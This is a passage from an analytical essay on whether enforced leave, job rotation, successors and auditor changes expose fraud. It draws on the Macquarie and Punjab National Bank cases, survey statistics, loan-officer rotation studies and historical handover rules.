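A few phone calls would probably have exposed him much earlier. In August 2000 Allfirst's auditors sampled 25 transactions to see whether the back office had confirmed them. Only one was a currency option, and it was genuine, although about half of the 63 currency options on the bank's books were fictitious. The investigators estimated that checking four more currency options would have given the auditors a better than 95 per cent chance of finding a false one. The hidden loss was $300.8 million at the end of that year and $674 million a year later.

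Promontory Financial Group and Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz nevertheless recommended that AIB strictly enforce the two-week policy, with no remote access and very little telephone contact. The Fed had been asking for much the same since 1996. Allfirst had the policy but let its trader ignore its most important requirement.

### Two weeks on the bench

At Macquarie, an Australian bank, a two-week break from taking risks came at the start of a fraud. In June 2020 Travis Klein, a fairly junior trader in the London branch, was losing money on freight derivatives. His supervisors told him to reduce his risk and take on nothing new for two weeks. Traders on the desk called this being "benched". It was meant to give someone who was losing money time to step back, watch the market and think again.

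Klein thought he could not sell his positions within days and did not want to disappoint his supervisors, so he booked fictitious trades to make it look as though he had reduced the risk, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which records his admission. He was benched for as long as the Fed's minimum absence, but he kept his access to the trading system and could still make false entries. Similarly, Cronin had twice ordered Rusnak to stop trading but did not find the fraud.

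Klein went on for twenty months and recorded 426 fictitious trades. At first they showed up as discrepancies when the back office compared the bank's trades with the exchanges' records, and he cancelled them after a few days. He then found that the comparison left out trades with a future clearing date, so he gave his false trades such a date and kept postponing it. Between June 2020 and December 2021 he was responsible for 9,269 cancelled, amended or backdated entries, which was more than twenty per working day and 70 per cent of his desk's total. Some of these entries came from his genuine trading.

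The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) to Macquarie, which imposed a fine of about £13 million, does not list working from home or poor holiday cover among the failings, although the fraud ran through much of the pandemic. The regulator blamed the comparison with the exchanges, along with weak checks on daily profits, on amended trades and on the price quotes that traders supplied. Klein had falsified at least 46 of the 73 quotes he provided. An absence could still have mattered, because he had to keep changing the clearing dates. He presumably took some holiday in those twenty months, and he may have changed the dates while away or set them far enough ahead before he left. Or some trades may have appeared as discrepancies that nobody pursued, as had happened in July 2020.

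Klein gave many of his explanations by instant message. In November 2021 he cancelled a batch of fictitious trades and booked 23 new ones, which produced more than $50 million in backdated changes. In a private chat, he told the staff who checked his profits that he had "screwed up the close out date", and they accepted the explanation. This is relevant to New York's tiered rule because a trader on leave who still had chat but no trading system could have sent that message, even though he could not have changed the dates.

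Macquarie caught Klein on 23 February 2022, when a routine report showed that he had exceeded a risk limit. He had closed a fictitious trade and reopened it later the same day. He confessed at a meeting the next day and resigned. The bank lost about $57.8 million. It then began monitoring trades with deferred clearing dates and reaffirmed that quotes should come directly from brokers. Like Kerviel and Rusnak, Klein was working normally when a check he had failed to evade exposed him.

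### The 49 per cent

We can't judge from famous cases how often enforced leave works. The largest body of evidence is the ACFE's survey of fraud examiners, whose 2026 edition covers 2,402 cases investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. The median loss was $104,000, and a typical fraud went undetected for twelve months. The finding that median losses were 49 per cent lower at employers with job rotation and mandatory vacations comes from this survey.

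Porte Brown's summary also reports that losses were 50 per cent lower at organisations with a formal code of conduct, practically the same reduction as for rotation and vacations. A code may discourage some people from stealing, but it does not put a colleague in a position to discover the theft, so the lower losses are probably due partly to other precautions. This strengthens the suspicion that employers who enforce leave are also more careful in other ways.

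Size may also explain some of the difference in losses between employers with and without the rule. The smallest organisations in the survey, those with fewer than 100 employees, had the highest median loss, at $126,000. They also have more trouble rotating people or sparing them for a fortnight, as New York's small banks complained.

A subtler problem is that the survey includes only detected frauds. Suppose two groups of employers each suffer five thefts, of $20,000, $40,000, $100,000, $200,000 and $400,000. The first group has no leave rule and never discovers the two smallest thefts, so its median detected loss is $200,000. The second group has the rule, and stand-ins find all five thefts, so its median is $100,000. The rule appears to have halved losses, although both groups lost the same amount. It did help by revealing two more thefts, but the median doesn't measure that benefit.

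The error can also go the other way. Suppose that both groups detect every theft, but the leave rule deters the two smallest thieves. The group with the rule has three thefts and a median loss of $200,000, against $100,000 for the group without it. The rule has prevented $60,000 of theft, but the medians make it look as though it doubled the typical loss.

Comparisons of how long frauds last have the same flaw, because a fraud's duration can be measured only after someone finds it. If a new leave rule exposed several ten-year-old thefts, the employers who adopted it would look slow to detect fraud.

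The survey also leaves it unclear what employers with "job rotation and mandatory vacations" actually did. The category combines two different measures, and an employer can have a policy without enforcing it. Allfirst, for example, had a two-week vacation policy, so on paper it would have belonged with the employers that have the control.

A better test would compare similar employers that differ only in whether they enforce leave, and would keep looking for old frauds in both groups for years afterwards. New York's 2022 revision might allow a comparison with banks in other states. But federal guidance still recommends a two-week absence for staff at New York's banks, and large frauds are so rare that a difference could take many years to appear.

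## Records and counterparties the predecessor did not control

Even a strictly enforced absence achieves little if the successor sees only what the predecessor left for them. The successor needs an independent record, and then has to notice any irregularities it shows. Independent records can be hard to get. In Dixon, Crundwell handled the bank's statements, and forged confirmations fooled the auditors of Parmalat, an Italian dairy company.

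Counterparties can be as useful as documents because they remember what the predecessor agreed with them. At Punjab National Bank (PNB) in Mumbai, a customer exposed the hidden arrangement by asking for more of it.

### How reconciliation works

Suppose a bank branch guarantees its customers' loans from a foreign bank, so the branch must pay if a customer doesn't. A new manager takes over and asks the foreign bank directly for a list of every guarantee it holds from the branch.

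| Guarantee | Branch's ledger | Foreign bank's list | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $400,000 | $400,000 | $0 |
| B | $250,000 | $900,000 | $650,000 |
| C | $300,000 | none | −$300,000 |
| D | none | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Total | $950,000 | $1,800,000 | $850,000 |

The manager has to explain each difference. The difference for C is only a matter of timing, because the branch sent it on the last afternoon of the month and the foreign bank entered it the next morning. Somebody raised the amount of B after recording it in the ledger. D is missing from the ledger. Together, B and D could cost the branch $1.15 million more than its books show.

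If the manager had asked the foreign bank to confirm only the guarantees in her own ledger, she would not have learned of D, just as Crundwell's secret account was never on the list that Swanson used to read out to the bank. Comparing only the totals could also have missed both problems, because the totals would have matched if C had been for $1.15 million. Kerviel's new manager made much the same mistake when he checked only his desk's net position.

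### Guarantees missing from the books

The Indian government owns most of PNB. Three firms belonging to the jeweller Nirav Modi were customers of the bank's Brady House branch. They borrowed abroad using letters of undertaking, in which an Indian bank guarantees a loan that its customer takes from a bank overseas, usually to pay for imports.

A PNB officer would send the guarantee through SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other instructions, and the foreign bank would rely on it to make the loan. The officer was also supposed to record the guarantee in PNB's core banking system, its main internal ledger. A customer without an approved credit limit had to deposit a cash margin worth 110 per cent of the guarantee.

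Gokulnath Shetty, a deputy manager, joined the branch's foreign exchange department in April 2010. Prosecutors allege that he and others issued 1,214 guarantees to Modi's firms between 2011 and 2017 without a credit limit, full margin or ledger entry. The Court of Special Judge (CBI) for Greater Mumbai's *Order Below Exhibit No. 517* (2025) puts their total value at about $3.73 billion. SWIFT and the ledger were not connected, so a guarantee did not appear in the ledger unless Shetty typed it in.

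The branch had few papers either. An employee of one of Modi's companies told investigators that he used to deliver the supporting documents to Shetty and collect the bank's originals from him a few days later. *The Government of India v Nirav Deepak Modi* (2022), Westminster Magistrates' Court's judgment on India's request to extradite Modi from Britain, reports this and gives the fullest account of the case.

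Keeping the scheme going mainly meant issuing new guarantees, because the firms repaid old loans with new ones. According to BloombergQuint's *How Nirav Modi Pulled Off The PNB Fraud*, the firms repaid about three-quarters of what they borrowed. As long as the renewals continued, the foreign banks were repaid and had no reason to complain.

These are still allegations. Modi denies wrongdoing, and Shetty's lawyer has said his client is not guilty. Modi's lawyers argued in London that PNB had knowingly given his firms a largely unsecured facility for years, then caused a crisis by withdrawing it. If so, nobody hid anything from the bank. The judge found this argument implausible, partly because the guarantees were missing from the ledger, and decided that Modi had a case to answer. That is far from a conviction, and much of the evidence came from bank employees, who had their own reasons to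 deny knowing about the guarantees. In March 2026 a higher court refused to reopen Modi's appeal, according to Three Raymond Buildings' *Nirav Modi application to reopen extradition appeal refused* (2026).

### "The last several years"

Shetty retired on 31 May 2017. On 16 January 2018 Modi's three firms asked the branch for new guarantees worth about $50.6 million. Financial Advisor reported that Shetty's successor turned them down, but the statements in the London judgment suggest that someone more senior made the decision. Yashwant Joshi, a manager at the branch, took the request to Dinesh Bhardwaj, an assistant general manager, who told him to ask for a 100 per cent cash margin first. On 22 January the bank wrote to the firms asking for the cash and for a copy of any approval they had.

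The firms replied that they had held a revolving facility with the bank "for the last several years". They warned that if the bank delayed, they would default on credit they had received in February 2017. The branch had no record of such a facility. Bhardwaj also learned of eight guarantees to the same firms, worth about $44 million, that would fall due on 25 January. Shetty had issued them the previous February, and none was in the ledger.

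Bhardwaj applied an ordinary rule and did not need to suspect a fraud to do so. The bank learned from the customers' surprise that somebody had not been applying the rule.

On 29 January PNB complained to the Central Bureau of Investigation (CBI), India's federal investigators, about the eight guarantees. It found the rest by tracing its own SWIFT messages, according to a warning it sent to other banks (Sneha, 2018, *PNB's Confidential Letter To 30 Banks Reveals How Funds Were Swindled*). PNB was reconciling the messages with its ledger years late. By mid-February the bank had identified 150 unpaid guarantees to Modi's firms, worth just over $1 billion. Including dealings with companies run by his uncle, Mehul Choksi, it put the fraud at $1.77 billion, about forty times the amount in its first complaint.

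The SWIFT messages were not a strictly independent record, since Shetty was allegedly responsible for sending them. But he could not take them back once the foreign banks had received them and lent money because of them. That made the messages good evidence of what PNB owed, but not of whether any diamonds or pearls had changed hands.

Choksi's companies also used letters of credit, another kind of bank promise to pay. Staff did enter these in the ledger, but for a small sum, and then raised the amount by SWIFT. The Hindu's *Choksi firms caused over ₹130-cr. loss in 2017* reports that the charge sheet lists 58 letters of credit whose amounts were raised after they were issued. These resemble guarantee B in the example, while Modi's resemble D. A successor who only checked that each letter had an entry would have approved all of Choksi's.

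### Checks that should have come first

PNB could have caught the fraud before Shetty retired, because its rules required the branch to compare the SWIFT log with the ledger by hand every day. "Only one activity would have nailed the whole act at the incipient stage," the bank's investigators wrote of this check in an internal report that Reuters reviewed for Onmanorama's *Lapses at many levels of bank led to huge PNB fraud* (2018).

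The branch was supposed to send monthly reports on these comparisons to a regional office. In 2017 the office received two of the twelve and still certified that the branch was complying. Senior inspectors visited Brady House ten times between 2010 and 2017 and reported no problems. India's central bank had warned banks in August 2016 about a similar SWIFT fraud at another state-owned bank.

Under PNB's policy, Shetty should have handed over his post after three years, but he stayed for seven. The bank ordered his transfer three times and never carried it out. The Wire reported that the central bank found PNB's internal auditors had not commented on the failure to rotate staff, although the policy required them to. The first false guarantee dates from March 2011. If Shetty had moved on time in 2013, a successor would have received the firms' renewal requests after about two years rather than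 nearly seven.

### Why it took more than seven months

Nobody raised the alarm between Shetty's retirement and January 2018, mainly, it seems, because his last guarantees ran for so long. The central bank allowed 90 days for credit of this kind, but PNB's investigators found that Shetty had given the firms more than 350 days. The eight guarantees due on 25 January 2018 were dated 9 to 14 February 2017. The last of the 150 was dated 23 May, a week before he left. If they had all run for 90 days, all would have been due by late August 2017, and the firms would have had to repay them or ask his successor for more.

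We don't know whether Shetty chose the long terms with his retirement in mind, but they gave the firms about five more months. The foreign banks could see that the guarantees ran for too long, and PNB later blamed them for overlooking this. But the banks expected PNB to pay, so they had little reason to ask about the terms.

A stand-in covering for two weeks could easily have missed all this, since Shetty could have arranged any renewals before he went away. A permanent successor is still there when the guarantees fall due, however long they run. Rotation is therefore better than forced leave at exposing this kind of dealing, although it can be very slow.

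### Did the fraud outlive the retirement?

Modi's firms were in touch with the branch well before January. Supriya Sakhare, who took over the import work after Shetty left, told investigators that she issued six guarantees to the firms in October and November 2017 on Joshi's instructions. She said Bhardwaj approved the first, with a full cash margin, but not the other five. A colleague recalled that the branch took the margins only after sending the guarantees. The six guarantees did not reach the ledger until 11 January 2018, and Sakhare and her colleague blamed the delay on system errors.

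Sakhare also said that Joshi told her in December he had met Modi and one of Modi's executives, who had asked him to keep issuing guarantees as Shetty had, with no ledger entry and without full margin. Prosecutors name Joshi as a conspirator. But the CBI left the six guarantees out of its case, and the judge accepted Bhardwaj's evidence that the bank had obtained the margins.

If Sakhare's account is right, the firms tried to recruit Shetty's successors before making the request that exposed them. Joshi would have known about the arrangement by December at the latest, but it came to light only when the matter reached Bhardwaj. The October guarantees also show that asking for a margin was not enough by itself to expose the arrangement, because the firms found the cash that time.

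Other reports that the fraud continued are weaker. The Statesman noted that six of the Choksi companies' letters of credit, worth $6.5 million in all, were due in June and July 2018, more than a year after Shetty left. His other letters seemed to run for less than a year, so the newspaper asked whether somebody else had approved these six. But Shetty may have given them longer terms. According to The Hindu, the CBI accuses him of issuing guarantees to another company, Chandri Paper, that were not due until January 2020.

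Gulf Times' *PNB scam began in 08, arrested officials reveal* reports CBI officials as saying that the guarantees were issued and renewed until January 2018. News Nation quotes the agency as saying that most were issued or renewed in "2017-18". India's financial year starts in April, so that period probably includes Shetty's last two months at work. The 150 unpaid guarantees to Modi's firms all date from before he retired. There is decent evidence that somebody tried to keep the arrangement going, but much less that anyone succeeded.

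### When the other party gives it away

A predecessor can hide papers from a successor but may have less control over what a customer tells the successor. Modi's firms needed new guarantees to repay the old loans, so they had to ask whoever now had the power to issue them. When that person questioned the request, the firms defended it by describing the arrangement.

The other party to a hidden dealing will expose it to the successor only if they need something soon and don't know how to get it quietly. A predecessor going on two weeks' leave can warn a customer to wait, and one who is retiring can say which colleague is likely to cooperate.

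Some counterparties can wait. Chandri Paper's guarantees were worth only $1.4 million and were not due until more than two and a half years after Shetty retired, so the company had no obvious need to contact his successor in the meantime. By the time the CBI opened a case against Chandri Paper, Shetty was already under arrest over the other guarantees.

A counterparty who is as guilty as the predecessor has good reason to keep quiet. According to prosecutors, Modi's firms were equally guilty, yet they still came forward, presumably because they could not repay $44 million without new loans. With enough cash, they could have paid off the guarantees as they fell due and never mentioned them. A contractor who has been bribing an official is under even less pressure and can spend a few months finding out what the new official is like.

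An innocent counterparty is more dependable. The Hong Kong branches of Allahabad Bank and Axis Bank had lent against the eight guarantees and expected their money on 25 January. If Modi's firms had kept silent and failed to pay, these banks would have had good reason to seek payment from PNB, only nine days after the date of the firms' actual request. A successor can write to counterparties on the first day, before any payment is due, to ask what they believe they have been promised. But the successor must get their names from a record like the SWIFT log, because the predecessor's own list may leave out the ones that matter.

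### When there is nothing to verify

A guarantee is hard information because anyone with the SWIFT message could check the amount, the date and the bank that received it. A lending officer's opinion that a farmer is honest and will repay is soft information, so a successor who disagrees can offer only another opinion.

Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri (2020), in *Costs of Job Rotation*, studied what happens to such loans when officers rotate. They obtained records of 43,771 crop loans that 14 rural branches of a partly state-owned Indian bank made between 2005 and 2012. Each branch had a single loan officer. The borrowers were small farmers who kept no accounts and filed no tax returns. Almost the only hard information about them was whether they had repaid the bank before.

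Two rules made the comparison possible. The bank moved its officers after about three years, and each loan fell due in a single payment after exactly one year. An officer therefore knew that a successor would probably have to collect any loan made in the last year of a posting.

These late loans did worse than earlier ones, though they should have done better if the prospect of a successor made officers more careful. The probability of default was 10 percentage points higher for loans made in the last six months of an officer's expected posting than for earlier loans, 18 points higher for the last three months and 22 points higher for the last month. Among loans to the same borrower, the differences were 11, 14 and 32 points. On average, 63 per cent of loans defaulted, but a default here means only that the farmer missed the due date. About 27 per cent went bad in the more serious sense used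 by Indian banks.

Bhowal and colleagues conclude that officers put less effort into choosing borrowers when another officer would have to collect the money. When such a loan fails, the first officer can blame the second for not pursuing the borrower, and the second can blame the first for a poor choice. The bank did not see how hard either officer worked, so it cannot tell who is right. Both therefore have less reason to try than an officer who handles a loan from start to finish.

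In their final months, the officers were less likely to lend to farmers with a previous default, the one thing a successor could check. The drop was 3 percentage points in the last six months and 4.5 in the last three. The effect is small, but it fits the idea that officers protect themselves by relaxing only where there is no hard information. Bhowal and colleagues contrast their results with those from a bank in Argentina, where loans to companies came with documents and interim payments, and rotation improved performance.

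An explanation less flattering to the outgoing officers is that they had been hiding bad loans by giving struggling farmers new ones to repay the old, and their successors stopped. The extra defaults would then be a sign that succession was working, much as at PNB. To test this, the researchers looked at officers whose transfers came late and who therefore had to collect loans they had probably expected to leave behind. These loans were still at least 15 percentage points more likely to default than the same officers' earlier ones, although no successor had handled them. This makes it unlikely that successors exposed the problem, though they may still have found some hidden bad loans elsewhere.

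Advance notice also seems to matter. Among loans that passed from one officer to another, those from officers who left on schedule defaulted more often than those from officers the bank moved early. Officers have more time to plan for a scheduled move, so the finding supports India's later decision to make forced leave a surprise. However, the researchers did not know why the bank moved some officers early, and they treat the finding as suggestive.

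The study is about neglect rather than theft, at one bank with unusually poor records, but a dishonest officer could create the same problem. Suppose Shetty had acted within his authority in approving a credit limit for a friend's failing business, entered every guarantee in the ledger and filed all the documents. His successor would have found complete records of a bad decision, but could not have told from them whether it was a favour or a mistake.

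The new officers seem to have suspected that some of the loans they inherited were poor. Farmers whose loans had passed from one officer to another waited 33 to 40 days longer for their next loan, even after repaying. The officers had little way to tell which borrowers their predecessors had chosen carelessly, so reliable farmers probably had to wait too.

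## Why a successor would look, and tell

A successor who finds something wrong may prefer to leave it alone. Reporting it can anger a boss who trusted the predecessor, and a newcomer has to defend the accusation while still learning the job. The fifth premise, that the successor reports the evidence to someone who can act, therefore depends on the successor having a reason to report it.

One reason for a successor to report a problem early is that more of the blame shifts to her the longer she waits. If a new loan officer reports in her first month that an inherited borrower is in trouble, the bank will blame whoever made the loan. If she waits until her third year, the bank will ask why she has been describing the borrower as sound since she arrived. Her predecessor can foresee this and may decide to report the problem first.

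*Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2008) tested this reasoning on the records of a large multinational bank in Argentina.

### The three-year rule

The bank's division for small and medium-sized businesses assigned each borrower to one loan officer, who recommended how much to lend and rated the borrower's risk every month. A rating of 1 meant the lowest risk of default, and 2 and 3 meant higher risks. Officers had to give ratings of 4 and 5 to firms already in default or foreclosure. Because the same officer made the recommendation and the ratings, an officer who recommended a large loan and later moved the firm from 1 to 2 was telling the bank that the recommendation might have been poor.

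The bank recommended that no officer keep a borrower for more than three years. It did not always follow this policy, but once an officer had been with a firm for 34 months, the pairing had a 58 per cent chance of ending within the next three months.

The researchers could not simply compare ratings before and after every change of officer, because the bank often moved a firm to a specialist when the firm defaulted, and in those cases the firm's troubles caused the handover. Instead, they relied only on the date of an officer's third anniversary with a firm. As that date approached, a handover became much more likely, whatever state the firm was in. Officers had taken on their firms at different times, so the anniversaries did not all fall in the same recession or boom.

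They also had to determine whether a worse rating came from a more candid officer or a weaker firm. They could compare ratings across banks because the median firm borrowed from seven, and Argentina's central bank collected the ratings each bank gave. If a firm was getting worse, the other banks' ratings should have worsened too. The main analysis covers 1,248 firms from December 1997 to December 2001.

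At the end of an officer's first year with a firm, firms rated 2 were 20 percentage points more likely to default in the following twelve months than firms rated 1. By the end of the second year, they were no more likely to default, and the ratings added almost nothing to what the other banks' ratings already showed. By the end of the third year, with a successor probably on the way, the gap was 28 points.

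The officers had rated firms too generously. Their average ratings became more favorable than other banks' during the first two years, and in the third year they downgraded the firms that were more likely to default.

The officers probably had the bad news all along and kept it to themselves. If they had just been getting to know their borrowers, their ratings should have become steadily more accurate. They also don't seem to have stopped paying attention in the second year. Each month they had to collect verifiable facts, such as cash flow and the value of collateral, and a computer turned these into a separate rating that predicted default about equally well throughout.

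The ratings also improved when the bank ended up leaving the officer in place, so the prospect of a successor was enough. The researchers estimate that the bank's lending to these firms grew by about 41 per cent relative to other banks' lending in the same period. This was presumably because the bank could now tell which of the firms were safe.

### Why it can pay to confess

Hertzberg and colleagues explain the officers' behaviour with a model of reputation. What follows is a simplified version with invented numbers.

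Suppose half of all loan officers are able and half are weak. Able officers make sound loans 80 per cent of the time, and weak officers 20 per cent. When a loan is going bad, an able officer notices 75 per cent of the time, and a weak one 25 per cent. The bank sees only what its officers report, and each officer wants the bank to think she is able.

If an officer reports that one of her own loans is going bad, the bank learns that she made a bad loan, which counts against her, and that she noticed, which counts in her favour. An able officer makes a bad loan and notices it with probability 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15, and a weak officer does so with probability 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20. The chance that the reporting officer is able is therefore 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.20), or 43 per cent.

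If her successor reports the loan instead, the bank concludes that she made a bad loan and also failed to notice it. The probability of this is 0.05 if she is able and 0.60 if she is not, so the chance that she is able falls to 8 per cent.

| What the first officer does | What happens next | Chance that she is able, in the bank's eyes |
|---|---|---|
| Reports the bad loan | Nothing more to find | 43% |
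| Keeps quiet | No successor ever comes | 50% |
| Keeps quiet | A successor comes and finds nothing | 62% |
| Keeps quiet | A successor comes and reports the loan | 8% |

Without a successor, keeping quiet is worth 50 per cent to her and confessing 43 per cent, so she keeps quiet. A successor is equally likely to be able or weak, which gives her an even chance of being exposed. Keeping quiet is then worth only 35 per cent on average, so she does better to confess.

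The successor's choice is easier. She did not make the loan, so reporting it shows only that she noticed it, which raises the bank's estimate of the chance that she is able from 50 to 75 per cent. This holds only while the bank regards the loan as somebody else's.

The model is about embarrassment, so it fits theft less well. A loan officer who admits a mistake keeps her job, with a slightly worse reputation. Crundwell would have gone to prison whether she confessed or Swanson found the account, so she had much less to gain by confessing first. The prospect of a successor might still discourage someone from starting to steal, but we can't tell from the Argentine ratings whether it does.

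### What exposure cost

The researchers had no data on the officers' pay, so they looked at how much business the bank later entrusted to each officer. An officer who downgraded a firm in the six months before a likely handover later managed roughly 10 to 15 per cent fewer firms. If a successor downgraded the firm in the six months after the handover, the predecessor later managed about 28 to 37 per cent fewer.

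The working paper puts the penalty for exposure at two to four times the penalty for confession in its introduction, and at four to five times later. The difference seems to come from whether the estimates adjust for the size and quality of each officer's portfolio. With those adjustments, the ratio is 2.3 when the researchers count firms and 3.7 when they add up loans. Without them, it is 4.5 and 4.1. The lower range is probably the better guide. The abstract of the journal version, *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2010), also reports that exposure by a successor does more harm than confession, but gives no ratio.

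New officers who downgraded a firm within six months of a likely handover suffered no detectable penalty. Of the findings, this one bears most directly on the fifth premise, but it is also among the less certain. Such downgrades were rare, so the estimate is imprecise and does not rule out a loss of up to about 18 per cent of the officer's firms, which would be as large as the penalty for confessing.

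Officers in the oldest quarter, those over 38, did not respond to the rule. They rated their firms in much the same way whether or not a handover was near, and bad news did not noticeably hurt their careers. Hertzberg and colleagues think this is because the bank had already made up its mind about them. The reasoning applies even more strongly to someone about to leave for good. When Shetty retired from Punjab National Bank, his successor could no longer damage his prospects there, so any fear of exposure had to come from the law.

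### Counting what successors find

Officers downgraded firms about ten times as often in the six months before a likely handover as in the six months after it. New officers reported hardly any problems, so a manager who judged the three-year rule by counting their reports might have underestimated its value.

The rule didn't cause all of those earlier downgrades, because some firms would have got worse anyway. In the half-year before that, downgrades were only about a quarter as common. If that was the normal rate, between seven and eight of every ten downgrades just before a handover were extra. Anyone counting only the successors' finds would have seen one disclosure and missed seven or eight that the rule had probably prompted.

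These ratios are rough because they come from running totals averaged over officers and months. When the researchers attribute the successors' downgrades to the predecessors who were exposed, the average nearly doubles and the ratio of ten drops to about five. Even so, most of the bad news came out before the successor arrived.

This complicates the case for making forced leave a surprise, as India's central bank does. The Argentine officers used their warning to own up. If the bank had replaced them overnight, their successors would have had more to find, and the bank would have depended on them to find it. But with a fixed date, the officers felt free to shade their ratings in the second year, when the handover was still far off. Hertzberg and colleagues suggest rotating people at random, which would keep up the threat without moving everyone. An officer who might lose responsibility for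 a firm next month has a reason to report bad news now, even if she ends up keeping the firm.

### Taking over from someone the bank has dismissed

In *Do Relationships Matter?*, Drexler and Schoar (2014) studied handovers at BancoEstado, the largest lender to small businesses in Chile. Between 2006 and 2008, some of its loan officers fell ill, went on maternity leave or resigned, and the bank dismissed 26. The borrowers ran very small businesses, and much of what the bank knew about them was in the loan officer's head.

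Although a dismissed officer could not have hidden a missed payment, he could have prevented one. Drexler and Schoar (2011) pointed out in an earlier draft, *Does Soft Information Matters?*, that he could keep the default rate down by giving a struggling client a new loan. This takes fairly little upkeep, because he has to do it only when the client runs short of money.

After a dismissal, the bank's approval rate for the clients' applications fell by 7.4 percentage points, from a usual level of about 88 per cent. Among clients already more than 60 days behind, the chance of default rose by 12.3 points, from a usual level of about 33 per cent.

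Other details suggest that the successors were refusing to continue something the dismissed officers had been doing. They made fewer new loans to borrowers in default than the dismissed officers had, while those who replaced officers who were ill, on maternity leave or had resigned showed no such drop. Approvals also fell by nearly 10 points more for the dismissed officers' long-standing clients. When an officer fell ill, clients borrowed more from other banks, but the clients of dismissed officers did not, perhaps because other banks also considered them bad risks.

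Drexler and Schoar think a new loan officer wants to start with a "clean slate". If he renews a doubtful loan and it fails, the loss counts against him, but if he refuses, the client defaults early in his tenure, when the loss still counts against the officer the bank has just sacked.

The evidence for this is weaker than in Argentina. BancoEstado chose whom to dismiss, and may have done so because it had already noticed the bad loans. The successors would then have been dealing with loans the bank already knew were bad, possibly on instructions, and Drexler and Schoar themselves suggest that the bank was trying to reduce its exposure. The rise in defaults is also ambiguous. Defaults among clients who were far behind rose by 8.5 points when an officer went on maternity leave, and nobody suspects those officers of hiding anything. Some borrowers may try less hard to pay when the person they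 know is gone.

A dismissal also makes it unusually easy to speak up, because the predecessor is in disgrace and has no friends left in the office whom the successor needs to keep happy. A stand-in, however, has to hand the portfolio back. At BancoEstado, absences for illness lasted about two months on average, and maternity leave between four and five. The returning colleague may not be grateful if the stand-in has refused a doubtful client. If the stand-in says nothing, the colleague will be responsible for the loan again before anyone can blame the stand-in for it. Forced leave of a fortnight therefore gives a stand-in little reason to report, so the employer has to supply one, for instance by making a written report part of the job.

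### Would successors exaggerate?

If new officers gain from finding bad loans, they might invent some. A gloomy first report also makes the next two years look better.

Hertzberg and colleagues rule out this problem by assumption. In their model, an officer needs proof to report bad news but not to report that all is well. They also offer some evidence that the bank they studied worked this way. New officers seldom downgraded borrowers, and when one did, the bank gave the predecessor less business, which it would have been unlikely to do if it thought new officers raised false alarms.

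Neither point is conclusive. New officers may have made few downgrades because their predecessors had already made most of them, and a bank can believe a false report. A better argument is that the outgoing and incoming officers' ratings predicted default equally well around a handover. If the new officers had been downgrading sound firms, their ratings should have predicted default less well.

Bhowal and colleagues argue that successors are likely to work hard on an inherited job when managers can verify the work. The Argentine firms had accounts and collateral that a manager could inspect. Soft information is harder to check, so a successor could exaggerate. A new officer in Chile could turn down a street trader without proving that the trader was a bad risk. Only 11 per cent of the clients whom replacement officers rejected borrowed elsewhere, so many of the refusals may have been sound.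 But the other banks knew these clients even less well, so they may also have turned away good ones.

An employer can reduce the problem by asking the successor for evidence and letting the predecessor respond to it. This takes time, and it is harder if the predecessor has left.

### Governments that made the successor answerable

The Argentine bank relied on its officers' ambition, while three governments wrote the successor's duty to inspect into their rules for taking office. The rules described here are the formal ones, which officials did not always follow.

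In Heian Japan (794–1185), a provincial governor at the end of his term needed a release certificate from the man replacing him. The new governor was supposed to compare the grain stores and other public property with the records, and sign only if nothing was missing. If he signed too easily, he risked being held responsible for any shortage himself. Without the certificate, the old governor could have trouble getting another post. The court set up an office around the end of the eighth century to examine the certificates and the disputes they caused.

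Spain used the *residencia*, an inquiry into an official's conduct at the end of his term, at home and in its American colonies. The official had to remain available while a judge heard complaints from people he had governed. For many local posts, the judge was the official's successor. This was a good way to reach counterparties, since a farmer who had paid a bribe could tell the new official. But the successor did not normally take on his predecessor's debts, so he had less reason to be thorough than a Japanese governor. He also knew that he would face a *residencia* himself in a few years, which might make him either fair or merely lenient.

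Under China's Qing dynasty (1644–1912), a new county magistrate had a limited time to check the treasury and granary he was taking over. If he reported a deficit, his superiors were supposed to recover it from his predecessor. If he accepted the accounts, he became liable for anything missing. This gave him a strong reason to check carefully, but not always a reason to report what he found, because his career depended on superiors who might have tolerated the deficit for years.

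Liability can also lead to a bargain. Suppose a new magistrate finds 1,000 taels of silver missing and thinks an inspector has a 30 per cent chance of discovering this during his term. Accepting the accounts would cost him 300 taels on average. If he reported the deficit, his predecessor would have to repay 1,000 taels and might also be punished. Any private payment between 300 and 1,000 taels leaves both men better off than a report would. They might settle on 500. The new magistrate could keep the money, leaving the treasury 1,000 taels short, and make the same offer to his own successor a few years later.

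If the chance of an inspection were 90 per cent, he would want at least 900 taels, and his predecessor might as well put the silver back. The government would then recover its money without learning that it had been missing. The new magistrate has inspected the treasury carefully in both cases, but whether his inspection helps the government depends on how likely someone else is to check it.

The two men could also collude without payment if the new magistrate wanted to use the same hidden arrangement himself. According to one witness in the Punjab National Bank case, Modi's firms hoped for something like this when they asked Joshi to carry on as Shetty had.

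Once a successor has signed for the accounts, he is liable for any shortage he missed, and reporting it later means admitting that he checked badly. He then has a reason to hide it, as his predecessor did. A tight deadline makes this more likely because he has to sign before he understands the accounts, but a loose one lets him blame his predecessor for his own losses. One compromise is to let him reopen the accounts for some months after signing if he can show that the shortage predates his appointment, which again requires an independent record from before he arrived.

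## What an outgoing auditor passes on and what a new one finds

A Qing magistrate had to decide how far to trust his predecessor's figures before he signed for the granary. Auditors face the same decision when they take over a company's audit from another firm, because this year's accounts start from last year's closing figures. The profession's written rules cover the handover, and researchers have studied thousands of changes of auditor.

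Forced leave removes the bank employee who may have been stealing, but a company that changes its auditor keeps the managers who prepare its accounts. If they are hiding something, the change does not interrupt the concealment, and they can answer the new auditor's questions themselves. The new auditor may still be better at recognising and reporting the evidence. Anything the outgoing auditor is hiding about its own work is more likely to be a check it skipped or a doubtful figure it accepted.

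### Questions for the old auditor

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the audits of companies listed in the United States. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2610*, an auditor should question its predecessor before finally accepting a client. The questions should cover:

- anything that might bear on the honesty of the company's managers
- disagreements with them over accounting or auditing
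- what the old auditor told the audit committee about fraud, illegal acts and weak controls
- why the old auditor thinks the company is changing auditors
- dealings with related parties, such as companies the managers own, and significant unusual transactions.

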